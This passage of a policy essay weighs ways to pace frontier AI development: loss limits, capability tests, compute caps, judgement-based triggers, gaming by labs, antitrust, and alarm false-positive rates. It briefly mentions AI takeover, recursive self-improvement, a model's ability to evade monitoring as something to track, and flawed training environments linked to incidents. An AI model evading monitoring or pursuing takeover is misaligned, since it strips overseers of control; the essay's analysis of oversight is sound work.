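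In the same essay, Pachocki calls for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until those exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. But the Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's two November essays on the subject include no outside check. Cotra supports basing limits on perplexity, calling it "a natural metric" for many ways of pacing AI (quoted by Mowshowitz).

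### Limits on abilities or computing power

Amodei started this debate in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
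3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei says pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that the company has done so. It does not mean halting training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

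*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. They include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Limiting the pace of AI requires a way to measure it, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) presents Pachocki's number as the missing measure. On November 30 Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete measure. Kaplan responded to Pachocki four days later. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan wants companies to track three things alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

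Kaplan's best argument against relying on loss is that a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, a stronger model with a higher loss. Tests of ability measure the danger more directly, but a lab can't run them until it has trained the model. It makes sense for a lab to use a loss forecast to decide which training runs need scrutiny, and ability tests to decide what to do with the trained model.

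In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the computing power that AI companies use for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and would then shift some of it to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

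Their example company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research. If it cut that to 15% and Cotra's simple formula held, with labour and computing power mattering equally, its rate of discovery would fall to

$$\sqrt{\frac{15}{64}} \approx 0.48$$

times its old level. Taking away more than three quarters of the computing power would therefore only halve the rate at which the company found better methods, although its training runs would also have to shrink. A cap like this has the advantage that nobody has to notice a warning sign for it to work. It also slows companies when nothing is wrong.

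### The case for judgement

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND. They recommend tracking how long AI agents can work alone, how models score on private tests, and how much AI researchers say AI helps them. They consider agreement among several imperfect signals more useful than any single definitive measure.

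The proposal includes explicit triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Reaching one would prompt decision-makers to revise their assumptions and plans, but wouldn't commit them to a particular step. The advice is mainly for governments, which have to prepare for several possible futures at once, but a company could use triggers in the same way.

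People using their judgement can respond to dangers that no rule covers, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. But they can also explain away a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the Hugging Face breach.

The RAND review finds that people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. A company that relies on judgement may therefore respond differently depending on who is in charge. A trigger that forces a review would at least ensure that somebody examined the warning sign, and the company could require a written explanation if it decided to do nothing.

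### Would companies game the limits?

If a low loss could stop a training run, a company would have a reason to make its loss look worse than it was. Kaplan argues that the company would give up almost nothing by doing this, because changes to training can raise the measured loss without weakening the model. But the company needs accurate loss figures to plan its own runs, so evaluators with the access Amodei proposes could compare the figures its researchers use with the ones it reports. They would probably catch a crude trick but might miss a subtle change to training.

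A company could also obey the limit and improve its models in other ways. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is a serious objection to a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's plan, which includes other measures.

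Ivanov uses his results on open-weight models to estimate how much a cap on loss could slow progress. If the results also apply to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain, the cap could at most halve the pace. The top score on the Epoch index now rises by 14 points a year. At half that pace, it would still rise by about 7 points a year, slightly faster than non-reasoning models have improved.

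Labs could also spend the waiting period finding better ways to train, a concern of Anthropic's that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* relays (Lorica, 2026). If they saved up those methods and used them all once they could go past the limit, they could produce the kind of jump it was meant to prevent. Something similar may already have happened at OpenAI, if gw is right that the steep fall in loss in 2026 came from a backlog of ideas. A series of closely spaced limits would reduce this risk, because companies would have to stop and test more often.

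A developer can get a low score on a capability test by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities, and it can get around a cap on computing power for capabilities research by relabeling the work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the cap. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but then companies couldn't use their remaining computing power for safety research.

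Rules that rely on judgement are the easiest to get around, because managers can decide that a signal isn't serious without having to manipulate a number.

### Can one limit apply to every company?

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different test data, so their figures aren't comparable. Mowshowitz doesn't mind this at first, because he cares most about how loss changes between models in the same family. Those changes are enough to track progress, but a single limit for all companies would require them to measure loss on the same scale. If each company set its own limit, it could choose a lenient one.

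An outside evaluator could largely fix this by testing every company's models on the same unseen text and measuring loss per character instead of per token. The companies would only have to let the evaluator run the test, not hand over their models.

Capability test results are easier to compare across companies, since every company can run the same tests. But Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into models' training data. Whoever ran the system would have to keep replacing the tests and work out the equivalent limit for each new one.

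Computing power is the easiest of these to compare and probably the most misleading. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations per training run (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). Many used far fewer. A limit at that level, where California's law also begins to apply, would have missed some of the world's strongest models. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* adds that different kinds of training yield different amounts of capability for the same computing power, so even an accurate total is a poor guide to the capability a company gained.

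### What would rivals learn?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves without obvious disaster, and the curves can give outsiders some warning. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Outsiders therefore know that a stronger model exists, but not when they can use it or what it does best.

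An automatic limit would reveal more to a company's rivals. If everyone knew that the limit was 0.70, rivals would learn from a company's pause that it had found a way to reach 0.70. Stopping itself also hurts a company's competitive position. According to the Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

Sarma and colleagues call sharing such measurements a collective action problem, because a lab that goes first may give away information and get nothing back. They suggest industry-wide commitments, or information-sharing agreements that governments help arrange. A company could also show the figures only to evaluators. This would protect its secrets, but the public would learn less, as happened when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

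Audited figures on computing power would reveal fewer technical secrets. If a company disclosed that 64% of its computing power went to capabilities research, a rival would learn something about its priorities but not how to copy its methods. A company that relies on judgement reveals the least, since it can announce a delay without explaining what prompted it, but this also makes the decision very hard for outsiders to assess.

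### Could an agreement break antitrust law?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to hold back better products could well be such an agreement, and it would be hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

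Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that labs could adopt "individually", which matters legally because a company that sets its own limit, whatever others do, has not made an agreement with a competitor. But it has no assurance that others will follow. If it promises to respect the limit only as long as its rivals do, the promise starts to look like an agreement.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Legislation would be the most reliable solution because companies would then be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. Altman says discussing perplexity would be a way to advance the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to develop safety standards. Discussing how to measure loss is probably legally safer than agreeing on how far to let it fall. Companies should also be careful about sharing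 private details of their computing power, since competitors can use such information to coordinate. An independent auditor could collect the figures without showing them to other companies.

A limit that applies to every company might also protect whichever one is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the limits, but a weaker reason to reject limits altogether, since Amodei is also asking for legislation and Anthropic later delayed its own next model.

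### How often would an alarm be real?

Suppose that one in ten large training runs produces a capability jump. A signal catches 80% of the jumps, but it also goes off in 20% of the runs without one. In 100 runs, the results would on average be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No jump | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The chance that an alarm is real is

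$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{8}{26} \approx 31\%$$

The signal is fairly good, but most alarms are false because ordinary runs are much more common than jumps. An alarm still raises the probability of a jump from 10% to 31%. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 3%.

Whether the company should act depends on what the response costs. Call that cost $C$, and call the harm it prevents when a jump is real $B$. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if

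$$0.31\,B > C$$

so the response has to prevent a little over three times as much harm as it costs. The next table shows how much delay three responses would cause over the 26 alarms, if the company waited for each to finish.

| Response | Delay per alarm | Total delay | Delay from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before wide internal use | 1 day | 26 days | 18 days |
| Closer tests for dangerous abilities | 2 weeks | 52 weeks | 36 weeks |
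| Long stop to training | 6 weeks | 156 weeks | 108 weeks |

A one-day review like the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview takes so little time and effort that a warning sign could trigger it automatically. The closer tests could also start automatically if training continues while staff run them on a checkpoint. The company would then use some computing power and staff time, but it wouldn't lose weeks of development.

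Tighter access is also worthwhile at 31%. A company can restrict a model to a small team in a secure environment and relax the restrictions later if the alarm was false. If it waits and someone steals the weights, the company can't get them back. The restrictions would slow down some researchers, but OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that much of their computing power could go to other models in the meantime.

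Stopping a large run for six weeks is much harder to justify on such odds. Over 100 runs, the company would lose more than two years to false alarms, and managers would be tempted to ignore the signal or raise its threshold. Most of that lost time comes from the length of the stop. An automatic one-day stop would cause no more delay than the review in the table, and would give people time to look at the evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches works in a similar way.

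A second test can also improve the odds before a long stop. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. Of the 8 real alarms, 6.4 would pass it on average, along with 3.6 of the 18 false ones. The chance that a jump was real would rise to

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+3.6} = 64\%$$

However, a company that waited for both tests to signal a jump would miss 3.6 of the 10 jumps instead of 2. The gain would also be smaller if the same fault could distort the results of both tests, for example if the answers had leaked into the training data.

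All these results depend on how often jumps happen. If one run in four produced a jump, 57% of the first alarms would be real, compared with 17% if only one in 20 did. Nobody has seen enough jumps to estimate the rate reliably, or to know whether any signal catches 80% of them.

A day's review or extra security would be worth starting even at 17% if the possible harm was large. The uncertainty matters much more for a long stop, where people have to weigh the follow-up tests, the harm the model could do and the quality of the existing safeguards. Embedded evaluators should see the same evidence while the run is paused, so that they can challenge a decision to restart before the company carries it out.
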